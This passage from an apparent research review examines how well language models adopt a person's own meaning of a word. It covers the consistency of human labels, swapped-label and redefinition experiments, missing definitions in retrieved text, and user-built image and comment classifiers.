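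A uniform default can still be a good first guess. Durstewitz had Gemini 2.5 Flash give word associations for 25 sensitive concepts. For 22 of them, its associations were closer to the average person's than people's were to each other. An average would show the same pattern, because it is closer to most people's answers than those answers are to one another. The distances between people's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as those between the model's repeated answers. Some of that gap is expected, because even a perfect imitation of one consistent person would vary less than a group of people.

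A model may also have other variants of a concept even if its defaults are uniform. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol a persona still makes their ideas more diverse. The result is about ideas rather than word meanings, but it makes it plausible that a prompt can bring out versions of a concept that the model wouldn't offer unasked.

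### Whether people's labels hold still

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category during labelling. According to Amershi's slides *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label. For six of the nine, the changes ran significantly more in one direction than the other, which random slips would not explain.

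Kulesza and colleagues addressed this by letting people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pictures of cats could put lions in one group and cat posters in another, then move a whole group after a change of mind. People revised more labels this way and labelled more consistently. Agile Deliberation, a later system, is also designed for concepts that change.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people's criteria changed within a single session. Nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, so that a tool could choose automatic checks that matched their grades. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how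 often this happened, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be clearly more than noise. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

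Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first ratings and had it choose new ideas. The new ideas seemed better at first, but the gain disappeared after the team corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. That correction relied on one idea per person, and the average change of 0.44 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ratings are noisy than that the raters' standards had changed.

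*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines a more openly subjective label. Two annotators judged, among other things, whether a use of antithesis in a research paper was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. Only seven of the first annotator's 19 changes and two of the second's 13 were into or out of "annoying".

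| Judgement | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal or politician is more similar (Marti and colleagues) | same session | 88% |
| Whether an animal or politician has a feature (Marti and colleagues) | same session | 86% |
| Which description fits a concept better (Durstewitz and Buehler) | same session | 89% |
| How to label a use of antithesis (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*) | same project | 76% and 84% |
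| Which category a page belongs to (Amershi) | four weeks | 82% |

The rates from a single session are probably too high because people may remember their first answers. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge this about their own rates.

### The best score a model could get

A model can match the moderator's labels more often than she matches her own when she labels the same comments twice. Suppose she has a fixed concept but mislabels a random 10% of comments each time. Her two labels for a comment agree when she slips neither time or both times, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that applied her concept perfectly would match 90% of her labels.

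She might instead be certain about 64% of the comments and label the other 36% at random, with even odds. Her labels would again agree 82% of the time, but no model could match more than 82% of them on average. These are the two extremes, so as long as her standard isn't shifting over time, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%.

The ceiling can be far lower on disagreement cases. Suppose her concept really differs from the model's default on 12 of her 100 comments, and she mislabels 10% of all comments. About 11 of the 12 real differences will show up in her labels. About 9 of the 88 comments on which she and the model agree will also look like disagreements, because she mislabeled them. That makes 20 apparent disagreements, of which a model that understood her perfectly would get only 11 right. A model that got 8 right would score 40%, when perfect understanding would score only 55%.

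She can fix most of this by labelling the 20 cases again on another day and keeping only those that get the same label both times. If her slips are independent, she will keep about 10 or 11 cases, and only about one of them will be wrong. But she will also lose comments she is undecided about, so her results will describe only the clearer part of her concept.

### What a changed label means

Suppose the cook marks beans on toast as unhealthy in March, because the bread came from a bakery, and as healthy in April. One of the labels may just be a mistake. People make such mistakes even when there is a right answer and they clearly know the concept. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that people who labelled 200 small photographs each were 94.9% accurate on average. The accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than ten percentage points in the second half of the session, though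 they presumably still understood the categories.

She may instead have discovered what she had meant all along. Perhaps she always cared about knowing what was in her food, and had never noticed that bread from a bakery she trusts meets that standard. In that case, her March label was a mistake about her own concept, and a model that called the dish healthy in March was right even though she disagreed. Testers should then score the model against her considered labels. They should also let her correct her earlier examples, because a wrong example may have taught the model the wrong rule. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants described something like discovery, saying that grading had turned up rules the written instructions left out.

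She may also have formed her answer on the spot. Perhaps her concept didn't settle whether bakery bread counted until someone asked, and her answers in March and April differed because of the dishes she had just been looking at. In that case neither label was a mistake, and a model that gives the "wrong" answer has failed to predict her answer without misunderstanding her concept.

Some of the evidence fits construction better than discovery. The two graders who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing what the model tended to produce. One of them also said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. In the colour experiment, a person's two choices for a word differed most when the population disagreed most about that word, as if each answer were drawn from a range of possibilities in the person's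 head. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about criteria drift. Some kinds of criteria became less common once people reviewed outputs, perhaps because the outputs narrowed their attention.

Having many people label the same dishes in different orders would help to tell discovery from construction. The order should make little difference to where people end up if they are discovering a concept they already have, but it should matter if they are constructing one as they label. Most people probably do some of both, with firm views on roast pork and none yet on bakery bread.

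Construction also makes learning harder to measure, because a person's standard can move towards the model's. When the graders relaxed their rule, more of the model's answers became acceptable although the model hadn't changed, which would look like learning in a before-and-after comparison. The cook can avoid this by labelling her test dishes before she sees the model's answers. If she changes a label afterwards, she should keep both versions, so that readers can tell how much of the agreement came from the model learning her concept and how much from her adopting the model's.

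## Can examples or definitions override a word's usual meaning?

When people label their own cases, a low score may come from labeling mistakes or from a concept that is still changing. Prompt experiments avoid both problems because the researchers choose the intended meaning. The researchers can also check how the model answers without their examples or definition, so they know both meanings that could determine each answer. The results depend heavily on whether the model has to infer the new meaning from examples or is given a definition.

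### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which two features of a text predicted its label equally well. In one prompt, all the texts labeled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labeling rule could be sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on texts that the two rules would label differently, such as positive restaurant reviews. As with the cook's disagreement cases, each answer had to match one rule or the other, and a model with no preference would match each about half the time.

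The experiments used two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023: davinci, which had only pretraining, and text-davinci-002, which also had instruction training. Given 16 examples, both were much more likely to sort reviews by sentiment than by the alternative, whether that was topic, length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 answered the question researchers normally ask about such pairs, such as whether one sentence follows from the other.

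With online comments, neither model was clearly more likely to classify by toxicity than by other features, such as the religion or gender a comment mentioned. If a moderator's examples of abuse all happened to mention one religion, either model could therefore have learned the wrong rule.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. The table shows how often the answers matched that feature, averaged over features and datasets.

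| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight of the 16 examples replaced with ones that separate the rules | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is surprising because eight examples that separated the two meanings left text-davinci-002 close to evenly split between them. In the Bayesian calculation for the cook's collection, three such examples raised the probability of her meaning from 2% to 99%. The comparison is rough, because the learner in that calculation had only two rules to consider, but eight consistent examples should still have had a larger effect. Naming the feature in the labels worked slightly better.

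Results also varied widely between features. When the alternative was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the alternative was length, label words lowered the score slightly, and even the best change got it only to about 54%. The model could apparently switch to another familiar way of sorting texts, but it struggled with one that had little to do with their meaning. In this respect, "cooked from scratch" is more like the distinction between government documents and fiction than like length.

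These figures are mainly of historical interest because both models are long out of date. Most newer experiments on overriding a word's usual meaning use stated definitions or examples that contradict that meaning, so they don't show which rule a current model would choose when two fit equally well.

### Examples that contradict the word

The most direct way to contradict a word with examples is to swap the labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) did this on six two-label tasks. For instance, every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative". The prompts had 16 examples per label. The researchers scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, and one that adopted the swap would fall far below 50%.

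Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. That was most of the drop a perfect swap would have produced, which would have left accuracy at 9.7%, the share of cases the model originally got wrong. Small models hardly changed their answers. Accuracy for the original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell no further than chance, so the examples weakened the usual meaning without replacing it.

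Instruction training made the swap harder to learn. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31% on swapped labels, but the instruction-trained versions, called Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. Instruction training did help when the labels were "foo" and "bar", where the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat its PaLM counterpart by 9.6 percentage points. The training apparently made models better at learning new labels but worse at dropping the usual meanings of familiar ones. It doesn't always prevent a model from learning the swap, since text-davinci-002 also had instruction training and still reversed most of its answers.

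In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the lost ability. They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or words. A model can't guess the task from labels like these, so it has to use the examples. Although the training included no swapped labels, it raised scores on prompts that used them by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest.

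Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance, and afterwards their average was not significantly above it. A model at chance on a two-label task favours neither meaning. Symbol tuning did produce real reversals on some datasets, but it also lowered the smallest model's score by six to seven points on tasks with ordinary labels, where the usual meaning is helpful.

Adding more examples may not be enough to override a model's existing preferences. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave open models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When the labels opposed the models' existing preferences, performance levelled off before the models had fully adopted the new labels. Extra instructions helped, but no wording the researchers tried solved the problem.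 LLaMA-2 did learn to tell apart private messages written by two of the researchers, a distinction it could not have learned in pretraining, so novelty alone does not explain why the models failed to fully adopt the opposing labels.

Bigelow and colleagues, whose equation describes how examples add up until a model switches behavior, found a similar contrast. The language model they tested needed substantially more examples to adopt swapped sentiment labels than a persona.

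Changing a model's weights through fine-tuning is more effective than prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a task in which a model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The model did very badly with prompting alone and much better after fine-tuning, especially when both the training and test prompts contained examples.

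### An override rate of exactly zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, drew the stronger conclusion that small models can't learn swapped labels from a few examples at all. The experiments tested eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks, using up to eight swapped examples per prompt. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model on every task.

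The metric's definition guarantees this result. An answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the swapped label. For a positive review, the true label is "positive" and the swapped label is "negative", so no answer can match both. A model that swapped every label would score zero, and so would a model that ignored the examples. The tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because Krishna Kumar moved each label one place around a cycle, so that "sports" became "business" and "business" became "technology", and the new label never matched the true one.

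The study's accuracy figures are more informative. The task has only two labels, so any readable answer that doesn't match the true label must match the swapped one. The table shows how often each model gave the swapped label on one set of film reviews, calculated from these figures.

| Model | After one swapped example | After eight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 53% |
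| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 16% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 13% | 18% |

Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes, since the same models were wrong on 6% to 16% of reviews after eight correct examples. Even so, most of the models clearly moved towards the swapped labels, and two gave those labels more often than not. The models gave swapped labels much more often after eight examples than after one, and Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues had used 32, so the experiment can't show how high the rate can go. The results for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B fit the earlier finding about instruction training, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

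The figures support a milder version of Krishna Kumar's conclusion. On news articles with four topic labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%. More than a third of its answers were neither, so the examples disrupted the model's labeling more than they taught it the new scheme.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters can learn swapped labels to some extent. Some of these models use a different architecture from most language models. Size seems to affect how far a model follows contradictory examples, with no sharp cutoff below which it can't follow them at all.

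Swapped labels are an odd substitute for a personal concept. They contradict the usual meaning in every case, which makes them hard for a model to adopt, but they follow a very simple rule, which should make them easy to recognize. The cook's "healthy" agrees with the usual meaning for much of her collection, so many of her examples would seem to confirm the model's default, and the rule that explains the rest is harder to find than reversing the labels. A model could therefore learn swapped labels and still fail to learn her concept.

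### A new definition in the prompt

When a prompt states a definition, the model doesn't have to work out the rule, only use it in place of the usual meaning. Earlier models found this difficult. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winners, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new meaning. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with all the intended answers, but larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggested that larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

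This seems to conflict with the results on swapped labels, where larger models from around the same time did better. Both results can be true if larger models have stronger associations with familiar words and are also better at using the prompt. Which effect is stronger would then depend on the task.

Performance on these tasks improved later. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models trained with five times as much computation as the contest's largest and found that performance still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that newer models' results on the contest's tasks, including Redefine, mostly stayed flat or improved when the models reasoned for longer.

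Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave all 1,244 Redefine questions to recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinitions, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so a short definition was enough to override the meaning they would otherwise have used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the questions.

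#### What remains of the old meaning

A word's usual meaning can still affect a model that answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this effect with a test inspired by the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the probability of "forest", the correct answer under the definition, with that of "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. A control prompt gave the same definition to a word such as "class", which has no special connection with hospitals.

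The model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct assigned "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital" when the definition was attached to "class", but only about 3,000 times when it was attached to "doctor". "Forest" was much more probable in both cases, so a test that only counted correct answers would not have shown the difference.

All 11 open models in the study, with 1 to 9 billion parameters each, showed this interference on average. The old association typically reduced the odds of the new answer over the old one by a factor of 4 to 15. For most kinds of redefinition, the effect was larger when the model usually preferred the old answer more strongly. The exception was redefining a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big", where the strength of that preference made no clear difference.

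Interference was smaller in larger models and in those with instruction training. So instruction training helped models follow stated definitions, although it had made swapped labels harder for PaLM to learn. This makes sense if such training mainly teaches models to carry out explicit requests, because a list of examples with swapped labels contains no explicit request to give up the usual meaning.

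#### How one sentence can undo a definition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) compared a stated rule with an example of use in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one case, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 word pairs, the rule raised the average probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

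Without the rule, a sentence like "The letter eats crumbs" alone had almost no effect on the model's completion. The model didn't infer from one strange sentence that "letter" now meant "mouse". A person might not either, since the sentence could be nonsense.

However, adding one more sentence after the rule could reverse the result. If that sentence used the words in the opposite way to the rule, or merely used "mouse" in its ordinary sense, the model went back to preferring "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same pattern with four other wordings of the rule. They didn't let the model reason first, and they measured which word it would produce, which may differ from how it would interpret the word. But the cook still has a reason to check the examples she puts after a definition, because one carelessly labelled meal might weaken the definition more than she expects.

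#### Using a definition when told not to

Models can also follow a new definition too readily. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", for example, and asked nine models to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations. Even when the sentence suited the old meaning, they used the new one 64% of the time, compared with 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning. They also used the new meaning more often for rare words (79%) than for common ones (71%).

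The wording of the prompt mattered as well. Telling the models to use the definition even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin raised the rate to 84%. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered it from 75% to 57%. Repeating the definition five times in one place didn't help, but putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 87%.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to rely on what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any new rule. The models still used the new meaning 60% of the time, and seven of the nine did so in most of their translations. In all four families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one used new meanings more often overall. Some of these models seem to adopt whatever definition the prompt contains, so a high rate of using new meanings does not always indicate better understanding.

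Reasoning solved this problem for one of the three models the researchers tested with it. When told to ignore the rule, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning 29% of the time without reasoning and never with it. With reasoning, it still followed the definition almost every time under the other instructions. The two Qwen3 models, also with reasoning, nearly always used the new meaning, even when told to ignore the rule. A cook who wants her definition to apply to her recipes but not to her questions about breakfast cereals would need a model that behaves more like GPT-5.5.

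### When nobody supplies the definition

In all these tests, the prompt contains the new definition. Real documents often define a word once and then use it for many pages, and a system that searches them may show the model only a few passages, without the definition. Wu and Xiao describe a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause has no sign of the narrower meaning, and will probably conclude that the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list.

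Wu and Xiao studied such cases under controlled conditions by inventing vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were a mix of common words with new meanings, common words with their usual meanings, and made-up words. Models answered multiple-choice questions about passages that used these terms, with and without the definitions. The researchers also used real contracts, glossaries from Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

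Questions that used common words with new meanings caused the most errors. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of them wrong, compared with 25% of questions that used made-up words. A made-up word, like "bnik" in place of "abusive", has no usual meaning to mislead the model.

The errors were also hard to detect. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions, each once and then ten more times. Its first answer was wrong on 229, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. A majority vote corrected only 38% of the errors, and 35% of those on common words with new meanings. For these words, disagreement among the repeated answers and the model's stated confidence were both little better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Asking a model again, or asking whether it is sure, would therefore seldom reveal that it was using the wrong meaning.

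Supplying the definition helped a great deal, provided that it came from the source:

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | | |
| The model's own explanation of the term, written without the source | 71% | 86 | 79 |
| The source's definition | 97% | 209 | 6 |

An explanation that another model had written from the source scored 95%, nearly as well as the definition itself. The model's own explanation failed because it could only describe the meaning the model already had. Having a model define its terms before it answers, as is often advised, therefore adds little unless someone who knows the intended meaning corrects the definition.

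Definitions helped less in the contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%, and 157 of its 320 original errors remained. Some definitions refer to parts of the contract that the model hasn't seen, such as a list in an exhibit. Models had also written most of the questions and answers, and some were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 27, mostly chosen because two checking models disagreed, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original definition raised accuracy from 77% to 98%, so the benefit depends a good deal on how the questions are written.

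The results for the invented vocabularies are more reliable. Two models checked a sample of 20 of those questions and supported the intended answer on 18.

It is less clear that these models are bad at noticing a missing definition. They had to choose one of four answers and couldn't search for a definition or ask for one, so the only evidence is their confidence and their repeated answers. In some cases, the text may not have shown that a definition was missing. A careful human reader who saw only the contract's reporting clause might also take "Trademarks" in the usual sense, although a lawyer would probably wonder why it was capitalized.

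### What stronger models still can't do

Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies also show what a more capable model gains when it has no definition. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the same 456 questions, with these error rates:

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 71% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 50% |
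| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% | 17% |

The stronger model made far fewer errors when the usual meaning was correct, but only slightly fewer when it was wrong. The two models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. Still, we would expect this pattern if the passage often lacked the information needed to find the new meaning. More capability can't make up for missing information, and a better grasp of ordinary usage may even make a model more likely to choose the usual meaning. When GPT-6 Astra received explanations written from the source, its overall error rate on these questions fell from 18.2% to 1.8%.

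The best models have largely overcome the problem that Redefine exposed, at least when the rules are stated. Old associations still affected the probabilities in the small models Wang tested and had less effect in the larger ones, but nobody has measured whether the effect disappears in a model like GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence on rules that a model must infer is much older or comes from small models. Larger models were better at following swapped labels in 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so a current one would probably do much better. But none of these experiments gave GPT-6 Astra contradictory examples without a definition. Its 99.8% on Redefine doesn't show how it would do, because Redefine tests only whether a model will use a new rule it has been given, while the cook's labelled meals also require it to work out the rule.

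The cook can test these two abilities separately. Suppose the model has seen her examples and still calls the pork belly unhealthy. It may not have found her rule, or it may have found it but used the usual meaning anyway. If she then states the rule and the model gets the pork belly right, it probably failed to work out the rule from her examples. If it still gets the pork belly wrong, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and she should check whether her definition is unclear or the usual meaning is still interfering.

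## What happens when people teach models their own categories?

Outside such experiments, people such as cooks or moderators have to work out for themselves what they mean by a category, convey it to the model and then judge the result. Several studies since 2023 have followed people through this process, and the best of them score each classifier against labels from the person who made it.

Most of these studies report precision and recall. Suppose a moderator wants 35 of 100 comments removed as abusive. Her filter removes 40, and 28 of those are among her 35. Its precision is 28/40, or 70%, the share of its removals that she wanted. Its recall is 28/35, or 80%, the share of unwanted comments that it removed. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.75 here. A filter that defines "abusive" more broadly than she does will have high recall and low precision.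 F1 can overrate such a filter because it doesn't count comments rightly kept. Even a filter that removed all 100 comments would score 0.52.

### Six hundred labels from one person

In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) gave each of 14 volunteers the name and a short description of a visual concept, and let them decide what it covered. The concepts included "gourmet tuna", "healthy dish" and "stop sign". The stop-sign volunteer counted only real signs in traffic, not drawings or posters.

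Each volunteer typed a few phrases for things that belonged to the concept and for similar things that didn't. The system used these phrases to find images on the web, and the volunteer labelled 100 of them, taking under two seconds each. A small neural network then learned from the labels, using embeddings from CLIP or ALIGN, two models that represent images and text in a shared space. Next, the system picked 100 images the network was unsure about, the volunteer labelled them, and the network trained again. Five of these rounds brought the total to 600 labels, and the whole process took about 24 minutes.

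For comparison, the researchers built a classifier that used only the concept's name and ranked images by how close their embeddings were to the name's. This classifier, which relied on the word's usual meaning, did about as well as a network trained on the volunteer's first 100 labels. After 600 labels, the network was 16% better than the classifier. The network never received the word, which was used only to find images, so it had no default meaning to unlearn. A language model given both the word and the examples has a harder task because it starts with a default meaning.

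The volunteers also wrote instructions for crowd workers, with examples and notes on difficult cases. Three workers judged each image, and the majority decided its label. Stretcu and colleagues used "hard" for the seven concepts that were classified worst from the name alone. On these, networks trained on 600 labels from the volunteer did better on average than networks trained on 3,000 from the crowd.

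*Modeling Collaborator*, a follow-up by Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024), lists scores for each concept. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Concept | Volunteer, 600 labels | Crowd, 600 labels | Crowd, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourmet tuna | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Healthy dish | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
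| Stop sign | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Hand pointing | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of the seven hard concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of the seven easy concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

On the hard concepts, the score fell with five times as many labels, which should have largely averaged out the crowd's mistakes if they were random. We would expect this fall if the workers shared a meaning that differed from the volunteer's and the written instructions hadn't corrected it. But the scores for single concepts are noisy, and the score for "hand pointing" rose. When Stretcu and colleagues added 500 of the crowd's labels to a volunteer's 600, the networks also improved further on average.

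A hard concept is also not necessarily a personal one, since the seven include "astronaut" and "block tower". Even the volunteer for "healthy dish" described it conventionally, including salad, fish and vegetables and excluding fast, fried, sugary and fatty food. Toubal and colleagues asked PaLI-X, a model that answers questions about images, whether each test image showed a healthy dish. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.38. Since the volunteer had accepted 36% of the test images, PaLI-X must have classified about 95% of them as healthy. It was failing to apply the ordinary meaning of the term, so some of the volunteer's labels must have been used to correct this.

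Toubal and colleagues tried to automate the repair. In their system, a language model breaks the concept into simple questions, such as whether the food is tuna, asks PaLI-X those questions, and reasons from the answers. The user labels only 100 images, which are used to choose among six versions of the procedure. F1 on "healthy dish" rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

When this system labelled about 3,000 images per concept for training, the networks averaged 0.60 on the hard concepts, the same as with the volunteers' 600 labels. The averages match only because of "hand pointing", where the network scored 0.81 with the system's labels and 0.50 with the volunteer's. Without that concept, the averages are 0.56 with the system's labels and 0.61 with the volunteers'. Careful reasoning about a concept's ordinary meaning can apparently replace many of a person's labels, but the volunteer's labels still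 did better on "healthy dish", by 0.59 to 0.53.

### Filters for unwanted comments

In the image studies, people mostly just labelled examples. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) also let people use words. They asked 37 people without programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their videos about gun control had gone viral and to decide which comments to remove. Each participant first labelled 100 real comments and on average wanted 35 removed. Opinions differed a good deal, and for half of the comments, at most 75% of participants agreed on whether to remove them.

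The participants then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each. In one, they labelled more comments to train a simple statistical classifier. In another, they wrote rules that matched lists of words. In the third, they described unwanted comments to GPT-4 and could add examples.

Prompting produced the filters with the highest final F1, 0.141 above labelling and 0.105 above rules. The gain came from recall, which was 0.205 higher than with labelling and 0.232 higher than with rules. Precision didn't differ significantly between prompting and either of the other methods, and accuracy was almost identical for all three.

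With 35 unwanted comments in every 100, the higher recall means that prompting removed about eight more of them than rules did. Since accuracy stayed the same, it must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Some participants would accept this trade. One said that a filter that let unwanted content through was far worse than one that was too broad. But the higher F1 wouldn't be an improvement for another participant, who wanted to keep seeing comments from people with extreme views and said, "I don't want to fall into any echo chamber".

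On average, prompting reached 95% of its peak F1 within five minutes. Its precision rose slightly in the first two minutes, then fell slightly and levelled off. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments and seldom narrowed existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. Adding a category can catch more unwanted comments, but it doesn't fix an existing category that is too broad.

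Many participants felt the model took their descriptions too broadly. One couldn't get it to distinguish mild name-calling from serious attacks, and another couldn't get it to tell threats from comments that just used the word "kill". One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Some participants responded by listing the exact words they objected to, and others by pasting in comments as examples. But one complained that the model kept a comment they had already pasted into the prompt as something to remove.

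That last failure is probably rarer now. The model was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and it judged comments in batches of ten. The study also can't show whether descriptions work better than examples for teaching a model, because GPT-4 followed the descriptions while a much simpler classifier learned from the labels.

Precision may have stalled partly because the participants' criteria changed over time. They labelled the test comments before they built any filters, so a filter that followed their later criteria would score lower on those earlier labels.

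#### More control over the revisions

If narrowing a filter is hard, a tool that helps people do it might improve precision. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) tested such a tool with 16 students. Each student chose to filter either political hate speech or comments that shared knowledge about food and culture, and labelled 200 comments. The system used 20 of those labels to create a first filter, with a description and lists of what to catch and what to leave.

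The participants then revised this filter three times. They could pick one mistake and explain it, respond to a summary of similar mistakes, or edit the description directly. An automatic method also revised the filter for three rounds, using only the original 20 labels.

All 16 participants preferred revising with the tool, and on average they rated its revisions as more effective. But the two sets of filters scored about the same on the 100 test comments. The participants' revisions raised recall from 0.51 to 0.60, while precision barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.717. Wang and colleagues suggested that the test may have been too small to show the improvements people cared about. They also suggested that a few memorable corrections, or the effort people had put in, may have biased their ratings.

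One participant changed some labels while revising, after realizing that the filter "really should not have caught this comment". The participant had labelled the test comments before this change of mind, so a revision that reflected the new view could have lowered the score.

The researchers also let ten YouTube creators use the method for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, many for categories that no platform is likely to offer, such as speculation about the creator's love life or questions about living with a wheelchair. Some filters failed because the model lacked information. One was meant to catch comments unrelated to the video, but the model couldn't see the video. Another was meant to catch personal attacks on the creator, but it caught two commenters insulting each other. The researchers didn't score these filters on held-out comments, so the trial is better evidence of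 what people want to teach than of how well the model learned it.

### Working out the boundary first

People building the comment filters started with a rough idea and refined it as they noticed mistakes. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built a system to support that kind of refinement. They first interviewed five professional content moderators, who found it fairly easy to write a first definition of a visual concept but slow and frustrating to find the borderline images that would test it.

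A session on "healthy food" starts with scoping, in which a Gemini model divides the concept into parts and shows sample images for each. The participant decides whether smoothies and raw ingredients belong, and whether a picture of people cooking counts when the food isn't the main subject. These choices become a first written definition.

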